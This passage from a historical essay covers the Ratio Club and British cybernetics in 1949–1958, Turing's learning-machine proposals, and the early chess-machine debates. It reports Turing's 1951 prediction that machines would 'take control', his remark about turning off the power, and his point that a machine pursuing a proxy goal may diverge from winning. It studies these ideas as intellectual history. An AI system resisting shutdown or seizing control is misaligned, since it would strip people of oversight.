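| Cambridge University | Horace Barlow and William Rushton (physiology), John Pringle and Thomas Gold (zoology), William Hick (psychology) |
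| Colleges in London | Donald MacKay and Victor Little (physics), John Westcott (electrical engineering), Donald Sholl (anatomy) |
| Manchester University | Alan Turing (mathematics and computing) |
| National Hospital, London | John Bates, George Dawson and Pat Merton (neurology and neurophysiology), Eliot Slater (psychiatry) |
| Maudsley Hospital, London | Turner McLardy (psychiatry) |
| Telecommunications Research Establishment, Malvern | Albert Uttley (computing and psychology), Philip Woodward (mathematics) |
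| British intelligence | I. J. Good (statistics) |
| Burden Neurological Institute, Bristol | Grey Walter (neurophysiology), Harold Shipton (electronics) |
| Barnwood House, Gloucester | Ross Ashby (psychiatry) |

The members' backgrounds varied more than the table shows. Barlow, a doctoral student, was a great-grandson of Charles Darwin. Shipton had been a poor farm labourer before the Royal Air Force trained him as a radar operator, and he married a daughter of Clement Attlee, the prime minister. McLardy had been a prisoner of war in Silesia and survived one of the forced marches of early 1945. Slater had studied the genetics of schizophrenia in Munich in the 1930s.

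### What the members talked about

At each of the first few meetings, several members had about 25 minutes each to introduce themselves, in an order Bates took from a table of random numbers. Westcott took notes. Walter described his new tortoises, Ashby described the homeostat, Uttley outlined a digital computer he was designing at Malvern, and MacKay argued that a single number could not adequately define information. From May 1950, most meetings had a set subject, with one or more speakers and a long discussion.

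Husbands and Holland compiled a list of 38 known meetings from notices, members' papers and a list Bates made in the 1980s. Bates called off one of these, a visit to Bristol in October 1952, because too many members had to teach. Another twelve have no listed subject, mostly because they were introductory talks, laboratory visits or gatherings after a conference. The remaining 25 have 38 titles in total, excluding a session on the club's own future. The titles divide as follows, with doubtful cases classified by what is known of the talk.

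| Subject | Number of titles | Titles |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, nerves, senses and muscles | 14 | Among them "Noise in the Nervous System", "The Size of Eyes" and "Servo Control of Muscular Movements" |
| Machine intelligence, or machines and brains together | 7 | "Pattern Recognition" (twice), "Educating a Digital Computer", "Adaptive Behaviour", "Statistical Machinery", "On Ashby's Design for a Brain", "Perils of Self-awareness in Machines" |
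| Everything else | 17 | Among them "Elementary Basis of Information Theory", "Telepathy" and "The Chemical Origin of Biological Form" |

The members talked about nerves roughly twice as often as about thinking machines. Somebody else might put three or four titles in different rows. Dawson's talk on "The Signal to Noise Problem", for example, may well have dealt with brain recordings, his speciality. But no reasonable sorting would change the order of the first two rows.

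At most two of the 38 titles concern the powers or dangers of future machines. The title of MacKay's talk on self-awareness is the only one that mentions danger. Turing's "Educating a Digital Computer", of December 1950, is the second if a talk on how to make a machine intelligent counts as one on the powers of future machines. Neither speaker claims in his title that machines will outperform their designers or escape their control.

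### Ashby's list of topics

Ashby tried to influence the programme. In February 1950 he circulated a list of subjects for discussion, and in May a longer version with 28 numbered topics. Over half were questions about whether some principle from engineering or physics applies to the brain or the senses. Topic 2 was what evidence there is that random noise plays a part in brain function, and Pringle gave a talk on that in September. Topic 7 was what one can deduce from optical illusions using information theory. Topic 17 was which brain processes are digital and which are analogue, a question Barlow remembered the members discussing a great deal.

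Some of the other topics were stranger. Topic 27 was whether the members could agree on a conclusion about extra-sensory perception. Topic 28 was a machine for which time is a complex number, and whether it might explain the "spiritualistic" properties of the brain. The last suggestion on the first list, for use if all else failed, was the effect of alcohol on control and communication, "with practical work".

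Fourteen months before the first list, Ashby had published his story of a planning machine that takes over the valve factories. None of the 28 topics covers this scenario. Four concern the story's setting: steady states in economic systems, economic vicious circles, and how to reorganise the economy and the Civil Service to improve them "cybernetically". Topic 14 is how far machines can imitate life, but it is limited to "present-day machines". Topic 16 comes closest to the idea of a machine exceeding its designer. It concerns the principles that must govern a machine that, like the brain, "has to work out its own formulae for prediction". Such a machine may find a formula that its designer did not know. However, Ashby framed this as a design problem and did not ask what might follow if someone solved it.

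Ashby may have thought the planning machine too speculative for the club, or he may have wanted help with *Design for a Brain*, the book he was finishing. Several members felt that he quizzed them on whatever he needed for the book and took little interest in anything else.

### MacKay's talk on self-awareness

MacKay gave "Perils of Self-awareness in Machines" on 11 December 1952, at the same meeting as a talk by Merton on distinguishing incoming from outgoing messages in nerves. The title suggests a warning. MacKay may have thought that a self-aware machine would endanger people, or he may equally have meant that the machine itself would have trouble, because a system that describes its own state can run into paradoxes of self-reference, such as "this sentence is false". The members were interested in such puzzles. In November 1949 they had discussed answers to a logical problem set by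 Slater, and two months later he spoke to them on "Paradoxes are Hogwash".

A third possibility is that MacKay was warning his colleagues against careless talk. That would fit the doubts in his 1951 paper about inferring a mind from behaviour. It would also fit *From Mechanism to Mind*, an essay of about the same date that is almost certainly his, which uses the neutral word "artefact" for the machines it discusses so as not to beg the question. McCulloch would have been a likely target, since he thought a machine with knowledge of its own thinking would be easy to design. MacKay was a close friend of his and had spent 1951 working in McCulloch's laboratory in Chicago.

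*Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of John A. V. Bates* (Powell and Harper, 1995) lists, among the club's papers, letters between MacKay and other members about his talks of 1951 and 1952. These letters are the most likely source for what he said. The title alone is not enough to show that club members discussed machines escaping human control.

### What the records can prove

The same difficulty affects every other meeting, because nobody kept proceedings. The organisers of the American Macy conferences published lightly edited transcripts, so historians know who interrupted Ashby in New York in 1952 and what they objected to. For the Ratio Club, historians have Bates's box file of notices and letters, an envelope of papers that MacKay kept, Westcott's notebook, Ashby's journal, and recollections that survivors gave in interviews about fifty years later. Powell and Harper note that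 very little of Bates's correspondence with individual members directly concerns the meetings. Someone taped a discussion of the origin of life when the club visited Cambridge in May 1952, but the recording has not been found.

Sources differ even on simple facts. Husbands and Holland, in their article on McCulloch, put the first meeting on 13 September, although Ashby's journal supports the 14th. Powell and Harper say the club had at most fifteen members, which cannot be right, because they name more than fifteen. They also list papers about a meeting on 19 January 1956 that is missing from the list of 38.

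A talk's title is good evidence of what the speaker planned to cover, but little evidence of the discussion afterwards, which was the reason for having the club. At one meeting in 1950 Ashby talked with Gold and Pringle about how much information it takes to specify a machine, a question that led towards his 1952 paper on chess. We know this only because he recorded it in his journal. Husbands and Holland report that members often discussed what intelligent behaviour an artefact might show, and there is no reason to doubt this. The count of titles therefore shows fairly well which subjects the members considered worth an evening, but it cannot rule out that some of them talked informally about their worries over the future of machines.

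### Who paid for the work

Calling this setting "academic and state-funded" is roughly right about the money, but the description needs checking for each employer.

Ten of the twenty-one members worked or studied at universities, and three of those ten, Barlow, MacKay and Westcott, were still doctoral students. The Treasury by then supplied more than half of British universities' income, so the state paid for much of these members' research without directing it.

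Eight members worked for the state more directly. Bates had been on the staff of the Medical Research Council, the government's funding body for medicine, since 1946, according to the Archives Hub description of his papers. The council had placed him in the Neurological Research Unit at the National Hospital, where Merton also worked. Dawson and Slater were at the same hospital, and McLardy was at the Maudsley. Both hospitals had joined the new National Health Service in 1948. Uttley and Woodward were at the Telecommunications Research Establishment in Malvern, the country's main centre for military radar. Good worked for British intelligence.

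No member was at the National Physical Laboratory, the government laboratory in Teddington, when the club began. Turing had left for Manchester after the laboratory's managers failed to get the ACE computer built. Uttley later moved to the laboratory to run a division researching machine intelligence and the brain. In 1958 he organised a symposium there, and the club used the occasion to hold its last meeting.

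The remaining three members, Ashby, Walter and Shipton, worked for charities. The Burden Trust had founded the Burden Institute in 1939. Barnwood House depended on paying patients and began to lose them once the National Health Service offered free treatment. Barnwood House had hired Ashby to study the enzymes involved in electroconvulsive therapy. According to ashby.info, the medical superintendent supported Ashby when he began *Design for a Brain*, and Ashby's hobby gradually became his job.

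Eighteen of the twenty-one members were therefore state-funded, if universities count, but fewer than half were academics. The other three members are important because the homeostat, the tortoises and the valve-factory story all came from the two charities where they worked. The state still contributed some of the charities' hardware, such as the homeostat's bomb-control units. Walter bought so much surplus military electronics that Shipton, who was still in uniform, was sent to find out what he was doing with it. Shipton stayed because he and Walter got on so well.

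The phrase also leaves out how much of the state's share came from defence and intelligence. Good once brought the director of the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking organisation, to a meeting as his guest. The subject was probability, and the members spent much of the time discussing experiments said to show extra-sensory perception. These details suggest it was the meeting of 22 October 1953, when Good spoke on "Principles of Rational Judgement" and the agency was less than a year old. The visit shows how well connected Good was, but it is not evidence that the agency was interested in the club's work.

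As far as the records show, none of these employers had hired anyone to ask whether machines would outdo people. Carrigan (2019), in *Cybernetics and the dual-edged sword of disciplinarity*, quotes Pickering's description of the British cyberneticians as "outsiders to established fields of endeavor", whose subject offered no career path. The description fits Ashby and Walter, but it fits the Cambridge physiologists much less well, since they used the new ideas to do better physiology and rose in their own field.

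The club had no grant. The National Hospital provided the room and catering, which Slater's seniority there helped Bates arrange. Members paid for their own dinners and fares. In October 1951 Woodward told Bates that he had to use part of his annual leave to attend. The next month Walter wrote that he had trouble paying for travel from Bristol. Shipton's wife remembered him coming home in the middle of the night with his clothes smelling of train smoke.

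### Why the club stopped

Money and distance nearly ended the club after two years. The members met ten times in 1950 and six times in 1951. By the end of 1951, at least half of them had missed each of the last three meetings, and most of the absentees lived outside London. Bates called a session that December to discuss what to do. In a paper for the session, he set out options ranging from holding fewer, longer meetings to doubling the membership. He also mentioned a suggestion, never carried out, that members write a book together along the lines of Wiener's *Cybernetics*, "but somewhat tidier".

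They decided to meet six or seven times a year, to start at half past four so that there was time for two talks, and to hold some meetings elsewhere. Woodward proposed posting a parcel of informal notes from member to member, and Bates drew up a random route for it. The club met seven times in 1952, but the number of meetings fell again to four in 1953, three in 1954 and two in 1955.

Members also disagreed about what the club was for. Ashby wanted to turn it into a formal scientific society with open membership, perhaps called the Cybernetics Society. In 1952 he proposed admitting J. Z. Young, a leading anatomist who had been a guest at several meetings. Young was a professor and the head of Sholl's department. Sholl protested to Bates that the discussions worked because "one does not have to be on ones guard". The members considered the question in June 1952 and kept the rule against professors.

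The rule against professors could hardly have lasted, since twelve of the twenty-one members eventually became professors. Husbands and Holland give more immediate reasons for the club's decline. Careers and families left members less time. Some of the excitement of the early meetings had also come from a feeling of defying the establishment, but cybernetics had since become respectable, and Lord Adrian had praised it in a presidential address to the Royal Society. Turing died in June 1954. The members met ten days later and asked Bates to write to Turing's mother. In his draft, Bates said that whenever Turing spoke he "added something original".

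In May 1955 the club at last toured the west of England, going from Malvern to Barnwood House and then to the Burden Institute. Most members saw DAMS, Ashby's larger and partly random machine, for the first time. Woodward remembered a story, which may not be true, that when Ashby ordered a part with random connections, the engineering firm telephoned the hospital to check that he was not a patient.

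Nine members attended the reunion on 27 November 1958, after Uttley's symposium at Teddington. Bates recorded that Ashby and McLardy were absent "with expressed lack of interest". Those present proposed the names of some younger scientists but, according to Powell and Harper, decided to end the club in its existing form and suggested replacing it with a larger, informal symposium.

### How much the club mattered

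Husbands and Holland consider the club the most intellectually powerful and influential group in British cybernetics, citing its members' later work and some members' recollections. Barlow, who became one of the leading neuroscientists of his time, first learned about information theory when Bates sent him Claude Shannon's papers with his invitation, and Woodward's talks taught him more. He regarded "much of what I have done since as flowing from those evening meetings". Pringle wrote in 1981 that the club had been a most valuable stimulus when he was returning to biology after the war. Members also wrote 14 of the 22 full papers in the first issue of the main journal of information theory, which printed the proceedings of a London symposium held in September 1950.

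Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Bates chose people who were already outstanding, so their later success partly reflects his judgement. The symposium took place when the club was a year old, which is rather early to credit it with fourteen papers. The warmest testimony comes from surviving members who had enjoyed the meetings. Barlow's is the best because he could name what he had learned and from whom. In a later article, *The origins of British cybernetics*, Holland and Husbands (2011) acknowledge that the club is poorly documented and that its significance is hard to establish from published sources.

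Williams (2024), in his Oxford doctoral thesis *A serendipity of mavericks*, accepts that the Ratio Club was the most visible part of British cybernetics but holds that it was "neither the totality of British cybernetics nor its most significant dimension". He argues that earlier historians had concentrated on the club. He places it within a wider movement that ran from the end of the war to the symposium of 1958 and touched early computing, information theory, the philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence.

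The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a club can do a great deal for twenty-one people and still be a small part of a national movement. The high estimate looks right for Barlow's neuroscience, but Williams's view fits the evidence better for the idea that machines might exceed their designers. Ashby had published his warning nine months before the club first met, and Turing's talk of December 1950 discussed ideas from a paper he had already published that year. The club gave both men critics who understood them, and Hick later attacked Ashby's chess argument in print, but Ashby and Turing reached their readers and listeners through magazines, journals and the radio.

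## 1950 to 1952: Turing on teaching machines and on machines taking control

Ashby and Turing disagreed about which machines could exceed their designers. In 1948 Ashby had called the digital computer a "slave-brain" that could play chess no better than the person who instructed it. Turing, who was by then programming a computer at Manchester, thought a digital computer could learn as well as any other machine. He had to answer an objection from the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." People usually took her to mean that a machine can do *only* what we know how to order.

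Turing (1950) replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published in the philosophy quarterly *Mind* that October. He wrote that machines surprised him "with great frequency", mostly because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He expected critics to answer that such surprises reflected no credit on the machine. He also described a short program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict its answer to a new number from its earlier replies. Both examples show behaviour that somebody failed to foresee, but neither shows any skill. Turing could also have worked out each of the program's replies with pencil and paper, so it was unpredictable only to people who did not know how it worked. He needed a machine that learned in order to give Lovelace a better answer.

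### The child machine

The 1950 paper is best known for the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years machines would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. He guessed that such a machine would need to store about a billion binary digits. He wanted a quicker way to fill the store than writing the program by hand, because at his own rate of about a thousand digits a day the job would take sixty people fifty years, even if they worked every day and threw nothing away.

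Turing reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He suggested programming a child's mind and then teaching it, instead of programming an adult's. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that this small mechanism would be easy to program. He gave no evidence for the comparison. If a newborn brain contains a great deal of inherited structure, programming the child may be nearly as hard as programming the adult.

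Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. He likened this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He thought it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change to correct it, whereas evolution depends on random mutations.

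The teacher would use rewards and punishments. Turing defined these without assuming that the machine felt anything. A punishment signal makes the machine less likely to repeat what it did just before the signal, and a reward signal makes it more likely to. This goes beyond Ashby's homeostat, which did not come to favour settings that had worked before. Turing had tried the method on one simple machine and taught it "a few things", but his teaching was too unorthodox for him to consider the experiment a real success.

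He also saw that rewards and punishments are a very slow way to teach. If the teacher has no other means of communicating, each reward or punishment gives the pupil at most one bit of information. At one a second, filling a store of a billion bits would take about 32 years without a break. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted to use rewards and punishments to teach the machine to obey orders in some language, and to give the rest of the lessons in that language.

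Turing sketched how obedience might work in a machine that stores statements and draws conclusions from them. The teacher says "Do your homework now", and the machine records as a fact that the teacher said it. It also stores the statement that everything the teacher says is true. From the two it concludes that it should do its homework now, and its builders have made it act on any order it accepts this way. Its obedience depends on a single stored statement about the teacher. Elsewhere in the paper he remarked that processes a machine has learned are never completely certain, since otherwise it could not unlearn them. If the machine had learned to trust its teacher, it could presumably unlearn that too. Turing did not draw this conclusion, though Ashby had predicted something similar when he wrote that his planning machine would "recover" from its training.

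Finally, Turing recommended a random element. He regarded learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and thought trying possibilities at random would often work better than going through them in order. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, but this problem favours an orderly search. Someone counting up from 51 reaches the only answer, 81, on the 31st try, while someone picking at random would need about 150 tries on average. Random search does better when there are many solutions but also long stretches without any, because an orderly search can get stuck in one of those stretches. Turing thought satisfactory ways of behaving were probably numerous enough for this to apply.

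### What the teacher does not know

Turing used the idea of a learning machine to answer Lovelace's objection that machines cannot originate anything. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", whereas someone who programs an ordinary calculation tries to know the machine's state at every step. The teacher chooses the original program and the lessons, but not the rules the machine forms from them. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a radio talk of May 1951, Turing compared this to planting a seed, which comes up whether or not the gardener understands germination. If a program led a machine to do something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated it.

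Turing had already taken this position at a philosophy seminar in Manchester on 27 October 1949. *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the surviving notes of the discussion, records his remark that one may "play about" with a machine and get the right result without knowing why. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi objected that one can specify a machine completely but not a mind. Turing answered that nobody had specified the mind yet, and that the program of even quite a simple machine would be impossible to discover from outside.

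This is a good argument that machines can behave in ways their designers did not foresee. It does not show that they will be uncontrollable, and Turing did not say so. A dog's owner can expect it to come when called without knowing anything about its nerve cells. Turing likewise thought that the teacher might be able "to some extent" to predict the pupil's behaviour. Nor does the argument show that the pupil will surpass the teacher. In the 1950 paper, Turing only hoped that machines would eventually "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields".

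Turing presented these ideas to the Ratio Club on 7 December 1950, in his talk "Educating a Digital Computer". Husbands and Holland report that he recommended machines that learn during their lifetimes and improve over generations through a form of artificial evolution. Members remembered him on top form, and the discussion was long. No text of the talk is known, and nothing in the surviving accounts suggests that he spoke about machines taking control.

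In the Mind paper, Turing had treated the prospect of machines taking control as a joke. One objection he listed was that the consequences of thinking machines "would be too dreadful", so we should hope they are impossible. He thought people who felt this way needed consolation instead of refutation, and suggested they look for it in the transmigration of souls. This is a fair reply to people who deny that machines can think, because a dreadful outcome may still be possible. But Turing gave no reason to think that the outcome would be good.

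### "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory"

Turing took the consequences more seriously in a lecture of about 1951, which he began by disputing the common saying that you cannot make a machine to think for you. Most of the lecture is about learning. He proposed that the machine keep "indexes of experiences", lists of the situations it had been in, what it did in each, and whether the result was good or bad. When it faced a new choice, it would look up situations with similar features and use some rule to choose among the actions recorded for them. A schoolmaster would train it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. A random element would keep the machine's experience from completely determining its behaviour.

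In the last paragraph Turing assumed "for the sake of argument" that such machines were possible. He expected intellectuals to oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but thought this fear was probably mistaken because there would be plenty of work in trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had started, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could talk to one another to sharpen their wits. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

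Turing argued only for the first premise, that machines can learn from experience. He had a rough design and a small experiment, and he had answered the best-known objections. This did not prove that a machine could learn as much as a person, but it gave his listeners a reason to take the possibility seriously.

The premise that machines do not die is roughly true, since an engineer can replace worn parts and copy the contents of the store. This would give a machine an advantage over any one mathematician, whose decades of learning are mostly lost at death. The advantage over mathematicians as a group is smaller, because they write books and train students. The premise that machines could sharpen their wits by talking to one another has the same weakness, since people do this too. Machines would have to do it better or faster to gain an advantage.

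Turing could have made a stronger argument that machines would pull ahead by citing their speed. In the 1950 paper he had noted that the parts of a computer corresponding to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. A machine that thought as well as a mathematician and a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. But Turing mentioned this speed only as a "margin of safety", to make up for inefficiencies in imitating the brain.

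Turing only asserted the last step, from greater ability to control. He left at least three questions unanswered: what the machines would want, how they would act on the world, and why people would not turn them off. Greater ability does not always bring control. Turing was a far better mathematician than the managers of the National Physical Laboratory, yet they determined what became of his ACE computer. Ashby's story of the planning machine at least described how people might give up the power switch, while Turing left that explanation to Butler. He may have meant only that people would gradually leave more decisions to machines that were better at making them, which would not require the machines to have any ambition, but he did not say so.

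### The power switch

The radio talk of May 1951 is more cautious. It argues mainly from the point Turing had made to Ashby in 1946, that a single computer with enough storage and speed and the right program can imitate other machines. If the brain is a machine whose behaviour one could in principle calculate, a computer could imitate it too. Turing admitted that people might reasonably challenge the assumptions. The physicist Arthur Eddington, for example, had argued that quantum mechanics makes the calculation impossible even in theory. Turing also admitted that nobody knew how to write the program, and compared the task to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island without enough paper.

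This argument can show at most that a computer could equal a brain. Turing then added that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do", and asked where that would leave us. He gave no separate argument for this, apart from his belief that nobody could name a human ability that machines would never imitate. He said that people would feel greatly humbled as a species even if they kept the machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Here, unlike in the lecture, he treated being outdone and losing control as separate, so that people might suffer the first and avoid the second, though he did not say how likely that was.

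He compared the danger to the possibility that pigs or rats might one day supersede us, which nobody worries about because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and could certainly "give us anxiety". If it came at all, it would almost certainly come "within the next millennium". The lecture's "not take long" is consistent with this because it refers to the time after machine thinking has begun.

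Turing's talk was the third of five by British computer scientists, and the first three speakers disagreed about Lovelace's remark. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) compares the talks using the BBC's transcripts. Douglas Hartree of Cambridge agreed with Lovelace and told listeners that a machine carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Max Newman, the mathematician who had started the Manchester computer project, had reservations because even someone who writes a fairly short program may be unable to predict its course. Only Turing rejected the usual reading of the remark outright. Jones found only one review of his talk, in the BBC's magazine The Listener. The reviewer, Martin Armstrong, disliked the idea of a thinking machine but wrote that it did not frighten him and simply seemed to rest on a misuse of words.

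### Jefferson's objections

Geoffrey Jefferson, the professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, had been attacking the idea since June 1949, when he gave the lecture *The mind of mechanical man* to the Royal College of Surgeons. He would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. In response, Turing told The Times that research at Manchester would find out how far a machine "could think for itself". *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* points out that this was not the laboratory's official purpose.

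In the Mind paper Turing argued that Jefferson's standard was too strict. It implied that one could be sure a machine thinks only by being that machine, and the same would be true of any other person, including Jefferson. People avoid this difficulty through a "polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet compared someone to a summer's day rather than a winter's day, and the machine replying that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. He doubted that Jefferson would still call the machine's answers an "easy contrivance" if it could keep this up. Jefferson could have replied that he had better reason to believe in other people's feelings than in a computer's, because other people have bodies and brains like his own. But a machine might outperform people, or escape their control, without feeling anything, so those possibilities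 could be considered without settling this dispute.

In January 1952 the BBC brought Turing and Jefferson together with Newman and the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who led the discussion. Turing described teaching a machine that learned so slowly that it needed a lot of instruction. Jefferson asked whether the machine had been learning or Turing had, and Turing supposed that they both had. He hoped for a "snowball effect", in which each thing a machine learned would make the next easier to learn.

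Jefferson's more serious objection was that human thought depends on a body and an environment. People think while hungry, tired, worried about money or distracted by sex, and they have to deal with surroundings that resist them, none of which is true of a computer. *The Action of the Brain* (Greif 2018) supports part of this criticism. It finds that Turing treated a learning machine as largely self-contained, with an environment made up mostly of what the experimenter fed into it, whereas Ashby built the environment into his model from the start. Braithwaite suggested that a machine might need something like appetites to notice what mattered and learn from it. Jefferson also could not see how a machine could dislike a program and refuse to run it. Newman answered that somebody could program such a refusal, but that it would look like a trick.

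These exchanges bear on the gap in Turing's lecture, because a machine that wants nothing and cannot refuse an order has no reason to take control. If Braithwaite was right, however, a machine able to learn widely would have to want something, and its wants might conflict with its owners'. None of the four drew that conclusion. Newman asked Turing how long it would be before a machine stood a chance in the imitation game with no questions barred, and Turing said at least a hundred years. His 1950 forecast of fifty years was for an easier test, which lasted only five minutes and which the machine could pass while fooling the interrogator less than half the time.

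Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers as *The Essential Turing* (2004), thinks Turing and Newman easily deflected most of Jefferson's remarks. That seems too generous on the question of environment, where Braithwaite gave the best reply and conceded part of Jefferson's point. Sara Turing, in *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), a chapter of her biography of her son, recalled that he faced most of the objections with only "mild support" from Newman. Her friends who knew nothing of the subject found the programme amusing and could mostly follow it.

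### Who heard Turing

The five texts reached very different audiences.

| Text | Date | Audience at the time | In print |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" | October 1950 | Readers of Mind | October 1950 |
| "Educating a Digital Computer" | 7 December 1950 | The Ratio Club, with I. J. Good as a guest | No known text |
| "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" | About 1951 | The '51 Society, Manchester | 1959, in Sara Turing's biography |
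| "Can Digital Computers Think?" | 15 May 1951, repeated 3 July | Listeners to the BBC Third Programme | 1999, in Copeland's edition |
| "Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?" | 14 January 1952, repeated 23 January | Listeners to the BBC Third Programme | 1999, in Copeland's edition |

The Third Programme was the BBC's most intellectual radio service. According to Jones, a typical broadcast had about 90,000 listeners in 1949, and the figure does not seem to have grown in the next few years. Academics and artists were over-represented, though a survey that year classed 35 per cent of the audience as working class. So tens of thousands of people probably heard Turing say that machines might outthink us and that we might have to turn off the power.

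The audience for the lecture is harder to establish. The Turing Archive's catalogue entry for the typescript, *AMT/B/4*, describes it as a lecture given to the '51 Society at Manchester. Copeland says that *The '51 Society* was a BBC Home Service discussion programme, made in the BBC's Manchester studio, in which a guest gave a talk and a panel followed. His source was the mathematician Peter Hilton, a regular panel member, whom he interviewed in 2001. Hilton was recalling events of fifty years earlier, but his account is probably the better one because he had taken part in the programme. If he was right, the prediction that machines would take control was also broadcast on the radio. The Home Service's most popular programmes had audiences in the millions, but the number of people who heard this one is unknown.

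The broadcast and the lecture left little for later readers to find. During Turing's lifetime, readers interested in his views on machine intelligence had to rely mainly on the *Mind* paper, which explains the child machine in detail and makes a joke of the fear that machines might displace us. It points to the idea of machines taking control only in its bibliography, which lists three chapters of *Erewhon*.

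## 1950 to 1953: can a chess machine outplay its designer?

In 1950 Ashby discussed with Gold and Pringle how much information it takes to specify a machine. The question concerned heredity as well as engineering, because if a complicated machine needs a long specification, an animal's genes must hold enough information to describe its brain in detail. Gold told Ashby that "the most complicated organisation" could come from "a single bit of information" if somebody had already set up the machinery to produce it. Husbands and Holland quote Ashby's journal entry on the conversation and say that Gold demolished his arguments.

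Modern figures support Gold. The human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells and roughly 100 trillion connections. Picking out one cell among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of where each connection leads would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters worth two bits each, or 6 billion bits. It is too small to hold the list, but it contains instructions for growth that a developing body uses repeatedly. Similarly, a computer program of a few lines can print the digits of π for as long as it runs, and the digits look random.

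Gold had removed one reason for thinking that a machine can never go beyond its designer's specification. But complicated behaviour is not necessarily good. If a designer makes ten yes-or-no choices and then lets the machine run without chance or outside influence, only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different machines can result. Each may behave too intricately for anyone to follow, and all may still play terrible chess, so somebody or something has to select a good one.

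### Turning a player's judgement into rules

Chess was a convenient test because everyone agrees on who has won. In early 1950 Claude Shannon published two articles on how a computer might play it. He reckoned that a player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and forty moves by each side give about 10¹²⁰, too many for any machine to examine. Shannon's machine would look a few moves ahead, score each resulting position, and choose the move that led to the best score it could force.

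The score was based on the designer's opinion of chess. In Shannon's example, a queen counted 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with deductions for badly placed pawns. The machine also gained a tenth of a point for each legal move it had beyond its opponent's total, because chess players value the number of available moves, which they call mobility.

At the London symposium on information theory in September 1950, Eliot Slater, one of the club's psychiatrists, presented statistics he had gathered on mobility in chess. He said that an advantage in mobility usually appeared several moves before he could detect a strategic advantage in any other way. In *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*, MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing all advised against building a special machine to play chess. MacDonald compared it to a machine that smokes tobacco.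 Stumpers had discussed Shannon's design with Max Euwe, a mathematician and former world chess champion, and both doubted that it would play better than an average chess club member.

Turing's main criticism was that a sign of success may be a poor goal. Mobility is a useful measure of who is ahead in ordinary play, he said, but it does not follow that a player should try to maximise it. He imagined someone who studies the laundry of men in various positions in society and concludes that sending many shirts to the wash each week is the way to get ahead in life. A machine that tried only to maximise mobility would probably bring its queen into the middle of the board early, where it has many moves but the opponent can repeatedly attack it.

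Slater replied that mobility comes before other advantages and so cannot merely result from them. This timing does not answer Turing, because a man on his way up may buy more shirts shortly before his promotion without the shirts causing it. Turing's point applies to every criterion a designer writes down. Points for queens, pawns and mobility are all substitutes for winning, based on how people have played in the past, and a machine that pursues a substitute hard enough may reach positions where it no longer correlates with winning.

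I. J. Good agreed that mobility was not enough, because it ignores tactics. A quiet position may need only a general judgement, but when one player threatens something, the machine has to follow the threats to the end. He proposed a number, τ, to set how forceful a move must be before the machine examines it. If each forceful move leads on average to *m* forceful replies, and *m* is below 1, the average number of positions to examine is 1/(1 − *m*), which is 2 when *m* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If *m* is 1 or above, the average is infinite. Good estimated that a single position might take from a tenth of a second to a hundred years, so he wanted the machine to raise τ when its time was running low. He added that a really clever machine would watch its opponent's clock and move faster when the opponent was short of time.

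Turing recommended that people who wanted to know how such rules behaved should try "paper machines", in which someone writes down a definite set of rules for playing and then follows them with a board, chessmen and perhaps a pencil. He suggested doing the same with "paper learning machines". A paper machine calculates no faster than its designer, so if it beats him, it wins because of its rules and not its speed. Ashby wanted to make almost the same comparison.

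### Ashby's argument of 1952

Ashby published "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?" in the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science in 1952. Shannon had already answered a simpler version of the question. *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (Scientific American, 1950), an extract from one of his articles, includes his remark that a machine might well defeat the designer of its program. He was thinking of the machine's speed and accuracy, and he noted that an irritated designer could weaken it again by making it search fewer moves ahead.

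Ashby excluded victories of this kind from the start. If the designer can see only three moves ahead, the machine may look only three moves ahead too, so it has to win by judging positions better. This is what he meant by "outplay", and it is a demanding version of performing better than the designer. Later summaries tend to omit this condition. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* repeats Ashby's contrast between a computer that received all its good moves from a programmer and one that remembers its successes and failures. But the second computer also examines more alternatives and decides faster, which are advantages Ashby had ruled out.

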